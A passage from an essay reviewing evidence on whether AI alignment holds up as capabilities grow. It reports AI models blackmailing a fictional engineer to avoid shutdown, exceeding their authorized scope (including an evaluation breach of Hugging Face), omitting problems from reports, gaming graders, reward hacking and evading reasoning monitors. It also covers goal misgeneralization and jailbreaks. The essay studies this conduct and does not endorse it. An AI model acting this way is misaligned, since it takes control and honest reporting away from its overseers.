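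Marks's most important objection is that human raters can reward only what looks good to them. If a model can earn a higher score with a subtle error that fools them, or by tampering with the sensors they rely on, then training favours deception. A preference for simple or easily learned values might select the right goal when two goals have the same loss, as in the earlier puzzle, but it doesn't help here because the wrong goal has the lower loss. Developers could stop training before the model learns to deceive, but he would then want a stronger argument that its alignment is already robust.

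Marks also describes a model that knows a lot about the world and has learned that its raters press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. For this model, "the button is pressed" and "the human is happy" are about equally simple goals, and Marks doesn't think it's obvious which one it will come to value. The model can't value the button before it knows that the button exists, and training can't reward it for fooling raters until it is good enough to succeed. Valuing the button and fooling raters could therefore both appear suddenly as models grow, without any leap like the human one. Of all the replies, this one gives the clearest account of how alignment could fail abruptly under the training that Pope and Belrose describe.

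Marks also questions their treatment of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules. Pope and Belrose call these a method of controlling AI, because a person uses them to steer the model. Marks replies that the developers wanted, for instance, a model that would never produce racist text, yet a little pressure is enough to make it do so. In a jailbreak, control passes from the developers to the attacker. Jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence that AI will escape human control altogether, but they do show that a developer's chosen values may not hold up against unusual inputs.

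Marks guessed that his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose was about whether each generation of AIs can help control the next. Greenblatt describes how this could fail even if every generation does useful work under supervision. The AIs might be deceptive all along and behave well only until they take on tasks that are extremely hard for people to check.

### Autonomous learning

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that the important change will come when AIs can improve without fresh data from people. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, for example, will come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes calls this kind of learning autonomous learning and divides it into three steps: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them.

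Pope had described a machine version of this in his rejoinder to Mowshowitz. Developers train a model on a data set and sample many outputs from it. A classifier, which might be another model, a person or a program that runs and scores the output, picks out the best. Developers then train a new model on those outputs and repeat the process. Each round makes the model more capable as long as the classifier's scores track real quality. In chess the rules settle who won, so the process can go very far. In most other fields, Pope expects the scores to stop tracking quality and the gains to end. He says the world would look extremely different if there were an easy way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better. Mowshowitz added that each model would inherit any flaws in the classifier, and that he would expect later rounds to amplify them.

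Byrnes thinks Pope underrates selection. Mathematicians built their subject without proof-checking software by relying on a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. He calls this sense discernment, and says it improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. He therefore rejects Pope's suggestion that an AI can't get far in a new field without gathering new data. Some scientists make much more progress than others from the same number of measurements, because they know what to measure and how to interpret the results.

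When Byrnes wrote, he thought public models did not have the full loop to any significant degree, partly because they couldn't permanently correct their knowledge after finding a mistake. He also noted that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. That is no longer true since the proofs of 2026, though he had already explained that a proof checker can do the selecting in mathematics. Law, business and moral philosophy have no such checker, so discernment matters most there.

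The loop affects alignment because each discovery gives the AI new options and ways of thinking, so the AI keeps creating its own distribution shifts. Each time, feedback from the world corrects its beliefs but not its values, as Yudkowsky had argued.

He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for this. He prefers to compare an AI's training to a person's lifetime learning, and evolution at most to an automated search over a few of the settings. To keep what he thinks is right in the old analogy, he replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, then leaves them alone until 2025. She returns to find astrology, ice cream, video games, hormonal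 birth control and drugs that people take to suppress the hunger she designed.

Pope could say that modern people learned from different data, but the humans in this story produced the new data themselves, as an AI running the loop would. Byrnes adds that people today have basically the same brains as the ones Ev tested, so the change didn't require a larger or redesigned learner.

Ev's surprise doesn't have to be unpleasant. Byrnes discusses Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans haven't gone extinct and still have children. He replies that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her whatever goal makes her pleased or horrified, and that the lesson is only that she couldn't foresee the result. A commenter noted that some of the drives she gave people have held up very well. People still avoid injury, though they now face cars instead of leopards, and a rule against killing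 humans might last as well if developers reinforce it strongly enough. The story is good evidence that drives can lead to unexpected behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it will be catastrophic.

Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, and Byrnes grants that developers can supervise AI much more closely. He considers three grounds for optimism. First, people might remain part of the loop and clarify their wishes after each discovery, but he expects someone eventually to build AIs that run the loop without people. Second, an AI might keep its good motives and use its inventiveness only on the task it was given. He considers this neither fine by default nor doomed. Third, developers might explicitly give an AI the intended goal, which Ev never did with genetic fitness. He thinks this could work, but the goal would have to survive every later round of discovery, and there is no precedent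 to show whether it would.

Part of his pessimism would remain even if Pope and Belrose were right about training, because it doesn't depend on how AIs generalize. He doubts that obedient AIs are enough for a good future, because people may tell them to do reckless things, just as governments already fund research on dangerous viruses. In 2023 he had written that he would expect an AI takeover even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, since someone would fail to use it.

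Another commenter thought the comparison with Ev was unfair to developers. The commenter argued that Ev gave humans a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal accounts, court rulings and works of philosophy, and developers can add what is missing with each new model. Byrnes replied that today's models haven't yet gone through the change he is describing, so observing them can't settle whether such detailed training would still work afterwards.

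## What experiments on trained models show

### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun provides the simplest demonstration that an AI can keep its skills in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play the game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent (the trained network controlling the character) still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

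This agent learned both its skill and its goal from a single reward. That fits Origin, the claim that values and capabilities come from the same data and the same optimizer. But only the skill carried over as intended, so the agent is a counterexample to the premise that things a system learns together also generalize together. Pope and Belrose need that premise to get from Origin to Persistence. Unlike contraception, the agent's behavior also meets Pope's definition of goal misgeneralization, because the same trained network played both the old and new levels.

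A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time, since a character crossing the level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right once it had passed it.

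In CoinRun, going right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward during training, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn. Belrose had argued that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and expected this to make hidden plots less likely. Here the same tendency seems to have led the agent to learn the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. So feedback from reality can correct a goal as well as a belief if training includes situations where the wrong goal loses points, but developers have to know which situations to include.

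A little contrary evidence in training isn't always enough to correct a mistaken goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese anywhere within a larger region around that corner. The agent still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though this only delayed its reward. It had come to value keys for themselves, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose squirrels value nuts.

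These agents were trained only on their games and could not infer what the designers wanted. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human aims, so they might learn the intended goal more often.

### The same code with a different purpose

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned already aligned language models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model with downloadable weights.

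Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, which rules out coding practice as the cause. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because the model practises the same skill as in the original experiment, but the examples suggest a different kind of assistant, one that helps with a class rather than one that harms a trusting user by slipping vulnerabilities into their program.

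This is some of the best evidence for Origin, since changing the data altered a model's values along with its coding habits. But it counts against Pope's rule that training mainly affects similar behaviour in similar situations, unless "similar" covers everything a malicious assistant might do. The insecure code was a narrow set of data, though not the random portion Pope had in mind, and it made the models behave badly well outside programming.

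The result doesn't give Soares much support either. He expects trained values to be shallow and to fail to carry over to new situations, but here the values spread further than the skill the researchers taught. The remaining question is whether good values spread as readily as bad ones. According to the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment. On that reading, the experiment mainly shows that earlier good training didn't last.

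MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found a similar spread in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its own models. Models that learned to reward hack, or get a high score without doing the task as intended, also began to misbehave in other ways. How far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the training framed the hacking. One way to change the framing is inoculation prompting, which means explicitly requesting the undesirable behaviour during training, so that a model that produces it is following instructions.

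A model can therefore learn different values even when the reward and the behaviour it reinforces stay the same. This supports a version of Origin that gives developers an extra means of control. It also confirms Marks's worry that flawed scoring can teach bad values, since the hacking came from ordinary rewards that the model had learned to exploit.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common interventions meant to fix emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers. The model may then pass the usual tests but still misbehave when some feature of the conversation resembles the harmful training.

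### Teaching values before skills

Pope and Belrose claim that models learn good values before dangerous abilities. This is more plausible if pretraining, which comes first and supplies most of a model's knowledge, also gives it good values. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

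A model can thus learn values early, but it learns them from whatever its training text contains, and much human writing about AI describes machines that turn on their makers. The same experiment that shows how developers could instill good values early also suggests that ordinary pretraining may instill some bad ones.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, researchers tried the method on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs that choose well, a second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and no safety training. They scored about the same on difficult science questions and programming problems.

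The good and bad documents had clearly opposite effects only on multiple-choice questions about fictional AI dilemmas, which were close to the documents' own subject. There, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. On most of the chat tests those two models scored about the same, and on one the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither set, and substantially better on two. On tests where a model uses tools to work through a task, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

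This bears on whether capabilities or values generalize further, but doesn't settle it. OpenAI measured alignment in situations less and less like those in the documents, and the difference between the effects of the good and bad documents faded. It did not measure how far the reasoning skills generalized in the same way, and brief training on fictional scenarios is a much weaker influence than all of pretraining.

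One of OpenAI's results supports the optimists. During reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers in technical subjects, scores improved on every chat test except one about blackmail. Measured conduct therefore improved along with capability. However, OpenAI warns that training on documents about alignment may simply make models better at noticing when they are being tested, and training in reasoning could do the same.

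### Teaching reasons

Anthropic had more success. Its earlier research had found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, which had worked well enough for models that mostly chatted but did not prepare Claude to act on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar dilemmas the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

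This resembles Soares's scenario on a small scale, because the model could work competently in a new kind of situation but its good behaviour didn't fully carry over. It also weakens the claim about order, because the model first learned partly from bad examples, and later training counteracted them only in some situations.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to close the gap. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 three kinds of fictional scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged the rates at which it did so.

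| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

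Examples of correct behaviour in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. The advice worked far better, even though in those conversations the user has to make the decision and the AI only advises. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it wants from Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate rose to 19 percent.

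The advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment of its conduct, where the direct training hadn't helped. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, directly on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on those scenarios. The direct training had made the test less useful as a warning without fixing much of the problem.

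This experiment is the most encouraging one for Persistence. Training on reasons for acting well seems to carry over to new situations where training on demonstrations does not, which suggests that a model can learn something more general than a habit. In one published example, the model considers blackmail, notes that its operators' decision to shut it down is legitimate, and reasons its way to complying, whereas Soares expects reasoning to work against shutdown. But people understood the dilemmas and could judge them, and the model had been trained on answers revised for that same kind of ethical quality.

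Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large enough set cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment with a smaller class of model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. This test differed from OpenAI's, which seemed to give the opposite result. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's rewarded only technical success, which is closer to what the pessimists have in mind when they ask whether alignment lasts as capability grows.

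The documents also differed, so the later training may not explain the whole contrast. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its tasks encourage it.

Their optimism about particular methods can be justified even if alignment training has a poor record overall. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Lindsey said that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers can evidently make good conduct generalize, but not yet reliably.

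### The jump of 2026

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the clearest sign of a jump in capability since Byrnes wrote. In November, people used Anthropic's Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, that the proof checker Lean can verify. If large advances in capability tend to break alignment, that year's models should show some sign of misalignment.

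In one early case, high capability came with better behavior. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes it as the company's most aligned model. One new test was based on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

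OpenAI had worked on the new model's alignment as well as its abilities, so this case is evidence about whether developers can align each new model as they build it, which Pope thought they could. It is weaker evidence about Soares's scenario, in which capabilities leap after the alignment training. A few days after publishing its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

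The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). People had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI planned to release it in October but cancelled the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

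The newer model was more independent and behaved worse than its predecessor, which is the combination the pessimists fear. This supports Mowshowitz's warning that success with one model is little evidence of success with the next. But the decline was a matter of degree, and OpenAI detected it before release, as Belrose had expected of developers who can test a model, reject it and go back to an earlier version. It is also impossible to tell from two successive models whether the added capability caused the decline, because a developer changes many things between them.

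OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of its system card by Mowshowitz (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. The argument is sound if models behave better because they know they are being tested, but a model can recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

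In a later review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one person's impression, but it resembles the router model's problem, where high ratings did not reliably mean working routers. It also complicates Soares's expectation that a capable AI will understand what people want but not care about it.

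On OpenAI's tests, alignment improved, slipped, then roughly recovered while capability rose throughout, so it did not collapse at the jump. These results fit Persistence if it means that developers can keep repairing alignment, but fit poorly if it means that alignment survives without repair. The results are worse for the claim that good values arrive before dangerous skills. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, a level above "High", while the model still omitted problems from its reports. Good values had therefore not clearly arrived first, although Pope had a higher bar in mind, abilities that could destroy civilization.

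The jump was also uneven. It was clearest in mathematics, where a proof checker can select valid proofs. A model that made equally large discoveries in military strategy or moral philosophy would be a harder test.

Current models are better evidence than Ruthenis allowed, but most evaluations test them on cases similar to their training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to testing a fork-recognizer on a new fork of a familiar design. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table would be a much harder test, and moving from a chatbot's work to running the world would be a change of that kind.

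Each of these measurements also depends on a person or trusted monitor who can tell when a model has lied or overstepped. *Returning to ARC* describes a point at which people can no longer recognize malicious behaviour even when an AI they don't trust points it out. Nobody knows when that point will come, and many methods of control may fail at once when it does. Beyond it, a low rate of observed deception could mean either that the model is honest or that its deception goes undetected, and the experiments so far give no way to tell which.
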